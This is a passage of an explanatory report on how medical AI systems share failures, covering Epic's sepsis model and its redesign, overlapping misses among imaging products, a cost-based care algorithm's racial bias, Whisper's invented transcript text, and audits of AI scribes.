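The training definition and the inputs were the same at every hospital, so both could have caused failures at many sites. These causes are inferred rather than established, because Epic has not admitted that they made the model inaccurate. The redesign is some of the best evidence for them.

### The 2022 redesign

Epic began work on a new version of the model in February 2021, four months before the Michigan validation appeared, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. It released the new version in 2022. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* cites internal documents, obtained by reporters, showing that Epic made the model rely less on antibiotic orders and recommended training it on each hospital's own data before use.

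Epic also adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition that requires evidence of organ dysfunction around the time of a suspected infection. The company told Becker's that this definition did not exist when it developed the first model.

The new version is a gradient-boosted tree model, a series of small decision trees in which each tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Epic still chooses the inputs and training settings, but each hospital can fit the model to its own patients. Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system, trained its copy on about 250,000 patient encounters. Hospitals with locally trained copies no longer run identical models, but a flaw in Epic's choice of inputs or its definition of sepsis could still affect them all.

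In the 2026 study, Wong and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 encounters. To compare the four health systems, they set each one's threshold so that the model found 60 percent of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUC | Threshold needed | Positive predictive value | Sepsis cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
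| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against relying on the model's scores from that period. At Michigan, this removed almost a third of the sepsis cases, for which the model could not have given a reliable warning.

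Thresholds do not transfer well between hospitals. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to find 60 percent of sepsis cases, while Emory could set its threshold at 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have missed many more of them.

The new version was more accurate than the old version at all four systems. At the same sensitivity, the old version's positive predictive value was only 7 to 14 percent. This is good evidence that the old version was part of the problem, because both versions scored the same patients, so sepsis was equally hard to recognise for both.

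The comparison is somewhat biased toward the new version. Each health system had fine-tuned it locally, and Epic had designed it around the definition of sepsis used in the test. Its alerts were also live, so they could prompt doctors to order cultures and antibiotics. Those orders made a patient more likely to count as a sepsis case, which could make the model look more accurate than it was. This effect was probably small, because the researchers found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch.

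The new version also lost less accuracy when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of recognising sepsis. Its AUC fell by 0.01 to 0.03, while the old version did not maintain moderate accuracy. This supports Wiens's suspicion about the old inputs, although Epic changed several things at once.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, found more mixed evidence on this point. They ran the new version on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham without showing clinicians the scores, so alerts could not influence treatment. The AUC was 0.89 under the Sepsis-3 definition and did not fall when they removed predictions made after orders for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. But it fell to 0.75 when they kept only predictions made before an order for lactate, a blood test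 that doctors often use when they suspect sepsis. The new model may therefore still get some of its accuracy from clinicians' suspicions.

Here too, the AUC depended on the definition of sepsis. The same scores gave an AUC of 0.94 under the definition used for US hospital quality reporting and 0.85 under the one used for public health surveillance.

False alarms remain common. In the 2026 Michigan results, a threshold of 14 would flag about 188 of every 1,000 patients, of whom about 25 would have sepsis. In 2021, the old model flagged 181 per 1,000, of whom 22 had sepsis. The new model detects a much larger share of sepsis cases (60 percent, up from 33), but staff would have about as many false alarms to deal with. This comparison is only rough because the two studies used different definitions and excluded different patients.

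In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, but more than 100 organisations still had the original, so a weakness that researchers documented in 2021 was still present at many hospitals. Waymo could replace the software in its whole fleet within weeks, but each Epic customer decides when to switch and may need to train the new model first.

### Did patients come to harm?

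The accuracy studies did not measure whether the sepsis model's errors made patients sicker or killed them, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 123* lists harm to sepsis patients only as an allegation. The model missed 1,709 cases in Michigan, but a missing alert delays treatment only if clinicians also miss the sepsis or if the lack of an alert reassures them.

False alarms could do harm by taking up time and making staff less likely to respond to the next alert. STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory*, which looked back after five years, reported that doctors had started ignoring the alerts or hospitals had turned them off. This makes harm plausible, but it doesn't show whether any patients received worse care.

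A trial at MetroHealth in Cleveland also provided evidence that the first version helped some patients. Researchers randomly assigned emergency patients to standard care or to care with the model's warning on display. Barey said that patients in the warning group received antibiotics almost an hour sooner, had shorter stays and lived longer. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than a comparison of different years. But the trial tested the warning together with a team of doctors and pharmacists who responded to it, and other hospitals may not have had such a team.

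Epic has also cited a 44 percent reduction in the odds of dying from sepsis, in a statement to Becker's Hospital Review for *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny*. The figure comes from a before-and-after study of the alerts at one health system. Dutta and colleagues warn that it may be biased, because the study identified sepsis from billing codes and the alerts may have led doctors to diagnose milder cases. If a hospital had 100 sepsis patients and 20 died, its death rate would be 20 percent. Diagnosing another 50 mild cases, all of whom survived, would lower the rate to 13 percent without preventing any deaths.

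Sepsis alerts in general may save lives. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies of deaths and found that patients had a 19 percent lower risk of dying where hospitals had introduced alerts. That result covers sepsis alert systems as a group, so it doesn't show whether Epic's model has done more good than harm. The 2026 studies of the redesigned version measured only how well it predicts sepsis.

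## Do medical-imaging systems from different makers miss the same patients?

Hospitals that ran Epic's sepsis model all depended on one company. A hospital that wants software to look for tumours on X-rays has far more choice. AuntMinnie's *AI devices vary widely in lung cancer detection* reports that radiology departments can now buy more than 300 AI products.

A second maker's imaging system can catch some of the cancers that the first one misses, but it gives little protection if both systems miss the same patients. Accuracy figures alone don't show whether they do.

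### What separate makers can have in common

Developers often use the same public image collections because labelled medical images are scarce and expensive. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many research groups built models to detect the disease on chest scans. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2021) reviewed 62 of these studies in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate for COVID-19* and judged none of the models fit for clinical use. Some groups took their images of patients without COVID-19 from a public collection of children's X-rays, while their COVID-19 patients were adults. A model can do well on such data by telling children from adults. Any team that used the collection this way risked the same error, even if it wrote all its own code. These were research models, so the review is evidence of a common flaw but not of harm to patients.

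Developers can also start from the same network. *Transforming Breast Imaging*, a review of mammography research, lists ResNet and RetinaNet among the common designs. Sharing a design doesn't by itself give two systems the same errors, because each network learns its weights in training. Shared errors are more likely if the developers start from the same pretrained weights.

The relationship between two models is closer still if one was made by retraining the other. Yoshida, Takamatsu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?*, tested three chest X-ray models from the Japanese company LPIXEL, which had made Software B by retraining Software A to raise fewer false alarms. On 1,847 examinations in which doctors had suspected lung cancer, A detected 65.8 percent of the abnormalities and B 62.5 percent. In one example, A marked a nodule that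 B missed, so even models this closely related don't make all the same errors. A, B and the third model, Software C, all did worst on the faintest abnormalities.

Similar labelling methods could also lead different products to miss the same patients. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* (Ardalı Düzgün, Taşçı and colleagues, 2026) compared two commercial products, one trained on about 300,000 X-rays and the other on about 4 million. Expert radiologists had marked the abnormalities in both sets. If radiologists tend to overlook some kind of shadow, they will leave it unmarked in both, and both products may learn to ignore it. Adding more images won't help if the people labelling them overlook the same kind of shadow.

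Makers may also choose the same limits for their products. A radiologist may become suspicious of a harmless-looking spot on a mammogram because it wasn't there two years ago. According to the educational website DenseBreast-info, only some AI tools compare a mammogram with earlier ones, and those tools check only spots that already look suspicious on the current image. AI therefore misses most cancers that people notice only because they are new. Makers could arrive at this limit separately, as with carmakers' rules for stationary objects, and still miss the same patients.

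### Counting the cases that every system gets wrong

Researchers can test for joint failure in medical imaging by comparing the observed share of joint failures with the product of the systems' error rates, as Toups and colleagues did with speech recognisers.

Suppose three systems each err on 10 percent of cases. If their errors are independent, all three should fail together on 0.1 percent of cases (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). If they actually all fail on 2 percent, joint failure is twenty times as common as it would be with independent errors.

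Even a ratio of twenty doesn't prove that the systems share a component, because some cases may be hard for any system. For example, three systems might each read images from 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have a disease that barely shows. If each system errs on 60 of these hard cases and 40 of the other 900, its overall error rate is still 10 percent. If the errors are also independent within each group, all three systems will fail on about 22 of the hard cases (100 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6) and almost none of the others. Joint failure is then about 22 times as common as multiplying the three overall error rates would suggest, even though the systems share no component.

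Researchers can correct for this by sorting the cases by difficulty and multiplying the error rates within each group. In this example, doing so would predict the 22 joint failures almost exactly. But if the researchers call a case hard because the models failed on it, they will mistake a shared flaw for difficulty. A separate measure of difficulty, such as whether human experts also got the case wrong, is better.

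To find out whether products miss the same cancers, researchers need to count only the patients who have cancer. Few people screened for lung cancer have it, so a count of all errors would mostly measure false alarms.

### Commercial systems, skin images and dermatologists

Toups and colleagues applied the test to eleven datasets. For each one, they had the answers of three commercial systems, from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, collected between 2020 and 2022. The tasks, none of them medical, were recognising spoken commands, judging emotion in photographs of faces and judging whether a piece of writing was positive or negative. On every dataset, all three systems failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

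Improving one system did little for the people whom every system failed. On average, cases that both competitors got wrong made up 27 percent of the cases a system could have improved on, but only 10 percent of its actual improvements. On one set of reviews, Amazon's updated system corrected 78 cases that all three systems had got wrong, but it also made new errors on 78 cases that the other two already got wrong, so the number that all three got wrong didn't change even though Amazon's accuracy rose.

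Toups and colleagues also studied medical imaging, using 656 photographs of skin lesions that biopsies had shown to be malignant or benign. They compared two models from published research, DeepDerm and ModelDerm, with two board-certified dermatologists. The models both erred on the same images more often than they would have if their errors were independent, but the dermatologists' results coincided even more. A second opinion from a person can therefore also be less independent than it seems.

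The models showed a racial disparity in joint failure, but the dermatologists did not. For images of the darkest skin, the share that both models got wrong was 8.2 percentage points higher than it would be if their errors were independent. For the lightest skin, it was 1.5 points lower.

Lower accuracy on dark skin would not explain this on its own, because the expected share already accounts for the models' error rates. A patient with dark skin would therefore gain less from a second model than those error rates suggest. A plausible but unconfirmed cause is a shortage of dark-skin images in both models' training data. The groups were small. With 656 images in three skin-tone groups, 8.2 points is about 18 images in a group of average size. Some of those errors may have been false alarms rather than missed cancers.

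Difficulty seems to explain part of the overall pattern. The two models failed together about as often as they would if their errors were independent on images that both dermatologists got right, but more often than that on images that both dermatologists got wrong.

For the commercial systems, Toups and colleagues calculated how much cases would have to vary in difficulty to produce the observed failures. Roughly a quarter of cases would need error rates about 3.5 times the average, which they considered quite extreme. With that mix of cases, three systems that each had a 10 percent error rate would all fail on about 1.1 percent of cases, eleven times the rate expected if their errors were independent. They expect that shared data or methods also contribute but could not test this. Connor Toups told Stanford HAI for *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) that nobody outside the companies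 knows what data they trained these systems on.

### Seven chest X-ray products on the same patients

In May 2026 the British radiologist Ahmed Maiter and colleagues published a comparison of seven commercial products for detecting lung cancer on chest X-rays. They ran all seven on images of the same 5,235 patients from one UK centre. Hall (2026) reports in *Comparative Radiology Study Reveals ‘Significant Variability’ with AI CXR Software* that 72 of these patients had a confirmed cancer visible on the X-ray.

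The best product detected 56 of the 72 visible cancers (77.8 percent), and the worst detected 15 (20.8 percent). Three products found more tumours than the radiologists had originally reported, and four found fewer. On the X-ray of an 86-year-old woman with a classic sign of lung cancer, three products marked nothing. Another marked the right area but labelled it a collapsed segment of lung and did not indicate possible cancer.

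The products also often disagreed about which patients to flag, according to EMJ's *Lung Cancer AI Detection Accuracy Varied Across Models*. Their agreement was poor, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.24, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

This suggests that the products' errors are far from identical, but kappa also depends on how readily each product flags patients. Among patients without a visible cancer, one product wrongly flagged about 2 percent and another about 41 percent. Suppose two products ranked every patient in the same order of suspicion, but one flagged the top 2 percent and the other the top 40 percent. They would agree on only 62 percent of patients, and their kappa would be close to zero, the level expected by chance, so products with low agreement can still share a weakness.

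Different thresholds don't fully explain the disagreement between products. Their AUCs, which don't depend on a threshold, ranged from 0.80 to 0.94, so the products must have ranked patients differently. Maiter and colleagues also found similar disagreement among the 72 patients with cancer.

Press accounts of the study do not give the number of cancers that all seven products missed, but it can't be more than 16, because the best product missed 16.

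| Comparison | Missed by each | Missed by all, if independent | Lowest and highest possible number missed by all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven chest X-ray products, 72 visible cancers | 16 to 57 | Needs all seven miss rates | 0 to 16 |
| Two chest X-ray products, patients with a visible nodule | 23.1% and 53.7% | 12.4% | 0 to 23.1% |
| Two CT products, 150 nodules | 19 and 22 | 2.8 | 1 to 19 |
| AI software and radiologists, 454 breast cancers | 183 and 211 | 85 | 0 to 183 |
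| Four breast-cancer risk algorithms, 1,225 later cancers | 984 to 1,097 | 606 | 438 to 984 |

### Where a second product would have helped

Ardalı Düzgün and colleagues tested the two chest X-ray products in the table on 1,707 X-rays at a hospital in Ankara. Each patient also had a CT scan, which shows the lungs in much more detail. Product A detected nodules in 76.9 percent of the patients who had one visible on the X-ray, and Product B in 46.3 percent. At least 30.6 percent of these patients therefore had a nodule that only Product A flagged. For fractures, the products' results differed for at least 54.8 percent of the patients who had one visible on the X-ray.

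Both products use a network design called U-Net, but sharing a design did not make them miss the same patients. They also responded differently to poor images. Hospitals often X-ray very ill patients in bed with a portable machine, which produces worse pictures. Product B detected 72.3 percent of the visible cases of fluid around the lungs on standard X-rays but only 44.7 percent on portable ones. Product A detected 85.6 percent on standard X-rays and 82.6 percent on portable ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

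On portable X-rays, however, both products raised more false alarms for cloudy areas in the lungs. This shared weakness doesn't show that they had a faulty component in common.

### A blind spot for faint nodules?

CT products give better evidence of a shared weakness. In *Identifying a Critical Blind Spot*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran products from GE and the Chinese company United Imaging on scans of 150 patients, each with a nodule that three radiologists had confirmed. United Imaging's product missed 19 nodules and GE's missed 22. In the main group of 100 patients, 12 of the 13 nodules that United Imaging's product missed and 11 of the 14 that GE's missed were ground-glass opacities, hazy patches that can be an early form of cancer.

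The missed patches had an average density of about −737 Hounsfield units for one product and −727 for the other. On this scale air is about −1,000 and water is 0, so the patches were only slightly denser than the healthy lung around them. Liang and colleagues call this a "−730 HU blind spot".

The name is too strong, because the researchers measured the density of only the nodules that the products missed. Without the densities of the nodules that the products found, we can't tell how often the products miss nodules this faint. It is still reasonable to infer that both products have trouble with faint nodules.

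The two products could miss the same nodules without sharing a component. United Imaging's uses a three-dimensional neural network and GE's combines older image filters with deep learning, but low contrast would be a problem for both. Both also missed a nodule that touched the chest wall, perhaps because each begins by separating the lungs from the surrounding tissue and removed the nodule with that tissue. That would be a shared design rule, but it is only suspected.

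Not every missed nodule was a cancer. Liang and colleagues point out that many ground-glass opacities of 5 mm or less hardly grow, and that finding them all could lead to unnecessary operations.

### Missed breast cancers

The clearest count of joint misses comes from a comparison of AI software with radiologists. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* examines 454 cases in which survivors developed cancer in the other breast. The software missed 183 of these cancers on the mammograms, and radiologists missed 211, including 145 that the software also missed.

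If their errors had been independent, they would have missed about 85 of the same cancers. The number they both missed was 1.7 times as high, and it could not have been more than about 2.2 times as high, because the software missed only 183 cancers in all. The correlation between their errors was about 0.54.

The software and the radiologists had no components in common, so much of this overlap probably came from the mammograms. Other examinations, such as ultrasound and MRI, had revealed the cancers that radiologists missed, and some of these may not have been visible on a mammogram. A similar overlap between two products on the same images would therefore be weak evidence that they shared a faulty component.

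AI and people have some different weaknesses. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* looked at 26 cancers that either AI or people detected and the other missed. The cancers that AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those that people missed. But the researchers chose the cancers because AI and people disagreed on them, so these cases can't be used to estimate how often both miss the same cancer.

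In *Performance of breast cancer risk prediction algorithms across mammography systems*, Rothwell, Payne and colleagues (2026) compared different makers' algorithms on a much larger scale, though for a different task. They ran four algorithms, some commercial and some from research, on 112,621 mammograms that the UK screening programme had judged clear, to predict which women would later develop cancer.

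When set to flag the 4 percent of women with the highest risk scores, each algorithm found between 128 and 241 of the 1,225 women who later had cancer. Often only one algorithm found a given woman, so using several would have found more of them. But even if no two algorithms had found the same woman, together they would have missed 438. Some of the cancers may not have existed at the time, so the misses were not necessarily errors in reading the images.

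Makers and researchers could publish better evidence fairly easily, because any study that runs several products on the same patients already has the data to count the patients that more than one product missed. But *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a systematic review of mammography studies, found relatively few that reported AI errors at all.

If two anonymous products miss the same patients, outsiders can't check whether their makers used the same data. An earlier comparison tested three products on women in a public screening programme, 739 of whom had breast cancer. All three makers asked not to be named, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists, AI make a great team in screening mammo*. Ardalı Düzgün and colleagues could not name the two products in their study either.

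### Models that recognise the hospital

An X-ray carries traces of the machine, settings and software that produced it. A model can learn to use these traces as a shortcut for predicting disease if patients at one hospital are sicker than those at another.

In 2018, Zech and colleagues found that a research model for detecting pneumonia performed worse on X-rays from an institution outside its training data. *Healthcare AI as Critical Digital Health Infrastructure* (2026) reports that they trained it on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 percent of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2 percent of the NIH X-rays. The model had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from these two hospitals but only 0.815 on images from Indiana University.

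Ranking patients only by the pneumonia rate at their hospital, without looking at the lungs, would give an AUC of 0.861 on the Mount Sinai and NIH images. The researchers then tested the effect of these rates by changing the training data. The model performed more consistently across all three hospitals when the training hospitals had equal pneumonia rates. When one rate was ten times the other, it did better on the hospitals it had trained on and worse elsewhere.

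Removing the traces of the hospital from the images would be difficult. Some were obvious, such as the metal markers technicians place beside the patient. But almost three-quarters of the small image regions the researchers sampled from NIH X-rays were enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 percent certainty.

This could produce a shared failure if several makers trained their models on the same hospitals' images. The models might all learn to associate Mount Sinai's traces with high risk and NIH's with low risk. A pneumonia patient whose hospital's images resembled NIH's might then get a low score from every product.

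Scanner differences don't affect every model equally, though. Rothwell and colleagues tested their four mammography algorithms on images from Philips and GE machines, and only one did significantly worse on one make than the other, with an AUC of 0.62 on Philips images and 0.69 on GE images.

### Pathology foundation models

The same problem has reappeared in pathology, where doctors diagnose disease by examining tissue under a microscope. Laboratories stain tissue to make cells visible, and the exact colours vary between laboratories. A pathology foundation model converts an image of stained tissue into a long list of numbers that developers can use to build tools for particular diagnoses. If the numbers encode the laboratory's colours as well as the disease, every tool built on the model also receives that information.

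*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten publicly available models and found that all of them strongly encoded which medical centre an image came from. Its "robustness index" compares the influence of biological features with that of features such as staining, and a score above 1 means the biological features have more influence. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a later study of prostate cancer models, only Virchow2 scored above 1, and only slightly. For the other nine, researchers could identify the medical centre with 93 to 99 percent accuracy.

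In the experiments, diagnostic classifiers built on these models used the encoded hospital information, which caused errors. When they identified the wrong type of cancer, it was because they confused the image with images of other cancers from the same medical centre. For instance, a classifier might mistake a lung tumour for another cancer because most of its examples of that other cancer came from the same laboratory and had the same shade of pink.

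*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* also summarises a study by Kömen and colleagues of 20 foundation models. Models with more training data tended to be more robust, but none was fully robust. The researchers tried correcting both the colours of the images and the models' numerical output, but accuracy still dropped between medical centres.

These results come from research tests on public models. They show that hospital cues can change a model's classification, but not that any patient has been misdiagnosed because of them. They also don't show that the models fail on the same patients, since two models might both recognise a hospital's staining and still confuse different cancers. But a laboratory with unusual staining should be wary of assuming that a product built on a different foundation model will avoid the problem.

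## How did a shared prediction target and a shared speech model carry errors into many clinics?

A weakness in a pathology foundation model can carry over to the tools that other developers build on it. Two better-known cases in medicine also began outside the clinic. In one, health systems bought an algorithm that predicted how much patients' care would cost and used it to decide who needed extra care. In the other, software developers could build on Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, which sometimes writes sentences that nobody said.

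### Predicting costs instead of illness

US health systems use commercial algorithms to identify patients with complex needs for extra help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a widely used algorithm that affected millions of patients. At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients, with more signs of uncontrolled illness.

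The cause was the algorithm's prediction target, health care costs. Costs are a convenient stand-in for illness because billing systems already record them and sicker people usually cost more to treat. But access to care is unequal, and the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients.

Lower spending on a patient leads to a lower score, as an invented example shows. Suppose a year's treatment costs $2,500 per chronic condition for White patients and $2,000 for Black patients, who get fewer appointments. A White patient with four conditions will cost $10,000 and a Black patient with four will cost $8,000, so a model that predicts both costs perfectly gives the Black patient the lower score. If extra help goes to everyone with a predicted cost of at least $10,000, a White patient qualifies with four conditions but a Black patient needs five.

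The model can make this error without data on patients' race, because past bills and visits already reflect the difference in spending. A hospital would not find the error by comparing predicted costs with actual costs. It would have to compare the scores with a separate measure of health, as Obermeyer and colleagues did.

They estimated that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The estimate doesn't show how much healthier the additional Black patients would have become.

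Obermeyer and colleagues call the algorithm they tested typical of an industry-wide approach. This is a good reason to think that other vendors chose the same target, but the study did not test their products. The evidence of bias in the tested algorithm is strong and points clearly to the target as the cause. Bias in any other vendor's algorithm is only suspected until somebody compares its scores with patients' health.

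To fix the problem, a vendor has to choose another target and retrain the model, but some obvious replacements have a milder form of the same flaw. People who seldom see a doctor have fewer recorded diagnoses, so a model that predicts diagnoses would also understate their illness. Epic's sepsis model had a related problem, because its training data marked sepsis as starting when clinicians acted.

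### How a speech recogniser writes text during silence

OpenAI released Whisper in September 2022 after training it on 680,000 hours of speech in many languages. Whisper writes a transcript piece by piece, predicting each word from the audio and the words it has already written. When someone is talking, the audio leaves few plausible options for the next word. The audio carries little information during a pause, so the prediction depends more on which words usually follow one another.

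The correct transcript of a silence is blank, but the model may output a likely word instead of stopping. That word then influences the next, so one wrong word can grow into a fluent sentence or a repeating phrase. According to *Calm-Whisper* (2025), this word-by-word method amplifies Whisper's tendency to invent text.

In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens. They sent 13,140 segments of speech, averaging ten seconds, to Whisper twice, in April and May 2023. The segments came from interviews with people who had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and with a control group.

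The researchers ran Whisper twice on the same audio and checked the differences by hand, because invented text usually changed between runs while correct text stayed the same. They confirmed invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4 percent. This is probably an undercount, since they would have missed any invented sentence that was identical in both runs.

Those 187 segments produced 312 transcripts with invented text, and 38 percent of these transcripts had at least one of three harmful kinds of content. Violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes appeared in 19 percent, and made-up names, relationships or health conditions appeared in 13 percent. In 8 percent, the invented text imitated broadcasters, thanked an audience or gave website addresses. For example, after one speaker's sentence about Cinderella dancing with the prince, Whisper added a thank-you for watching.

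Whisper invented text in 1.7 percent of the segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2 percent of those from the control group. Pauses are a likely reason for the difference, because 41 percent of the aphasia recordings' length had little or no detectable speech, compared with 15 percent for the control group. But pauses alone are a poor predictor, since segments with invented text were 29 percent non-speech on average, compared with 26 percent for the rest.

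The researchers also sent the 187 segments to services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI, and found no comparable invented text. This comparison favours the competitors, because the researchers had selected segments on which Whisper failed, and a competitor might have failed on others. Still, it shows that the recordings alone don't explain the invented text, so Whisper itself is the likely cause.

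### Does Whisper still do this?

When Koenecke and colleagues retested the 187 segments in December 2023, only 12 still produced invented text. They thought OpenAI's updates the month before had probably helped. Retesting old failures can't reveal new ones, so they also retested 250 random segments and found invented text in one that had none in the spring. At that rate, the full set would contain about 50 new failures, more than the 12 that remained, though one case is too few for a reliable estimate.

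Later studies gave Whisper recordings with no speech, so any text it produced was invented. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), Barański and colleagues collected the phrases that Whisper invented most often so that other software could recognise and remove them. Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3 percent of their recordings, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026).

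*Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports a hallucination rate of 86.9 percent for the same version on a different set of recordings. Adjusting the model's internal signals reduced the rate to 27.3 percent, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech. The gap between 40 and 87 percent suggests that the rate depends heavily on the choice of sounds. Neither figure applies to a consultation, where people are talking most of the time.

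Whisper's fault could also spread to models trained on its output. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) notes that the developers of Distil-Whisper and Kotoba-Whisper trained those models on transcripts generated by Whisper. If the transcripts contained invented sentences, the new models could learn to invent text too, though not necessarily as often. *Calm-Whisper* cites evidence that Distil-Whisper invents less text than Whisper on long recordings.

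Other speech recognisers now invent text too. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), which is about whispered speech, not OpenAI's Whisper, tested several on noise that should have produced no text. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each produced text for 25.2 percent of the files, and Funasr-ASR for 29.3 percent. The problem is no longer specific to OpenAI, as Koenecke and colleagues had concluded it was in 2024. A clinic that finds invented sentences in its records therefore can't assume that they came from Whisper.

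### How much of this reaches patients' records?

*Psychotic Whisper*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, warned against using Whisper where nobody checks the output and said some clinical apps were starting to do so. If 1.4 percent of segments contained invented text, as in 2023, a 15-minute consultation of 90 ten-second segments would contain slightly more than one invented passage on average.

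The real number could be much lower, because Koenecke and colleagues tested OpenAI's general service, not a clinical product. The developer of a clinical product can cut out silences before transcription, adapt the model to medical speech or filter out phrases it often invents. *Calm-Whisper* argues that reviewers can recognise and remove most of the text invented during speech. This is plausible when the invented text is a thank-you to viewers in a medical history, but less plausible when it is a drug or symptom.

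Healthcare Brew (2024) warned that such errors could misrepresent patients with irregular speech and make their assessments inaccurate. How often this has happened is unknown. There is good evidence of a fault in Whisper, but only a suspicion that it has led to wrong records in many clinics.

### Twenty products and two recordings

Audits of finished products come closer to what doctors see. An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. Usually, a speech recogniser such as Whisper transcribes the consultation, and a language model then turns the transcript into a note. Either step can introduce errors.

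The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reviewed how the province's purchasing agency, Supply Ontario, had approved 20 scribes. The agency gave all the vendors the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals assessed the resulting notes. Every approved product made mistakes. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Nine invented information, such as a blood test nobody had ordered or a statement that there were no masses. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one test, including six that missed them in both. Since there were only 20 products, at least nine must have both recorded the wrong drug and missed mental health details.

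Performance in real use could be worse, because the vendors produced the notes offline. Although they had to declare the notes unedited, they could have run each recording several times and submitted the best result.

The twelve products that recorded a wrong drug did not necessarily use the same model. They all processed the same recordings, and twelve unrelated products could all get an unclear drug name wrong. The specific drugs they recorded would be better evidence. If all twelve recorded the same wrong drug, they might share a speech recogniser, or each might have selected the most common drug with a similar sound. The auditor counted the vendors that made each kind of error but did not link the errors to underlying models.

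The products did share a selection process. Accuracy counted for 4 percent of a vendor's score, while the vendor's presence in Ontario counted for 30 percent. A vendor could get zero for accuracy and still win approval. A weak test can let products with the same fault into many clinics even if they share no component. Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum scores in future AI purchases but rejected the Auditor General of Ontario's recommendation to give accuracy more weight.

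The minister responsible, Stephen Crawford, said the errors had occurred in testing, not in use with patients, according to Futurism's *Doctors' AI Systems Are Hallucinating Nonexistent Medical Issues During Appointments With Patients*. About 5,000 Ontario doctors use AI scribes, and officials have had no reports of harm to patients, according to Mondaq's *Double Checking Doctor Notes*. The lack of reports is only slightly reassuring, because doctors who notice a wrong drug in a note will probably just correct it, and they can't report errors they miss.

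The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, considers the inaccuracies manageable if buyers are disciplined and people review the notes. Ontario's guidelines tell doctors to review them, but the software did not have to make doctors confirm that they had.

### Three products on the same consultations

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports results for individual products without naming them. The researchers ran 142 recorded, simulated or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes. AI models flagged possible errors in the notes and then tried to refute each one, and the researchers counted only the errors that the models failed to refute. A physician on the team upheld 20 of the 21 errors in one sample, and an independent clinician upheld all 12 in another.

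| Product | What it received | Notes | Notes with a confirmed error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scribe A | Written transcript | 282 | 21.3% | 16.0–27.0% |
| Scribe B | Audio | 141 | 40.4% | 32.6–48.9% |
| Scribe C | Audio | 142 | 42.3% | 33.8–50.0% |

These figures can't be used to rank the products, partly because Scribe A never had to recognise speech. The rates also depend heavily on how strict the review is. Under the researchers' strict standard, 27.8 percent of a sample of 115 notes contained an error. When they told one of the same AI models to flag anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, it flagged something in 96.5 percent of the notes. The Ontario evaluators used yet another standard, so their results can't be compared with these.

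Fox and colleagues also gave the products no patient records, which may have made some errors more likely. In one consultation the patient's name was inaudible, and Scribe C supplied "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the share of all notes with a confirmed error from 31.3 to 24.8 percent.

Scribe A worked from written transcripts, so a speech recogniser can't have caused its errors. Yet several of its notes described patients as female when nobody had mentioned their sex. In one consultation, a doctor proposed a thumb splint and immediately changed to a wrist brace, but Scribe A recorded the splint as applied. Scribe B, which worked from the audio, made the same mistake. This error can therefore arise entirely in the writing of the note, without any mistake by Whisper or another speech recogniser.

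Only some of the errors were shared between products. Scribes B and C both described physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations, where no examination could have happened. A large group of notes left out a diagnosis the doctor had stated aloud, and all of these came from Scribe A, in both of its note formats.

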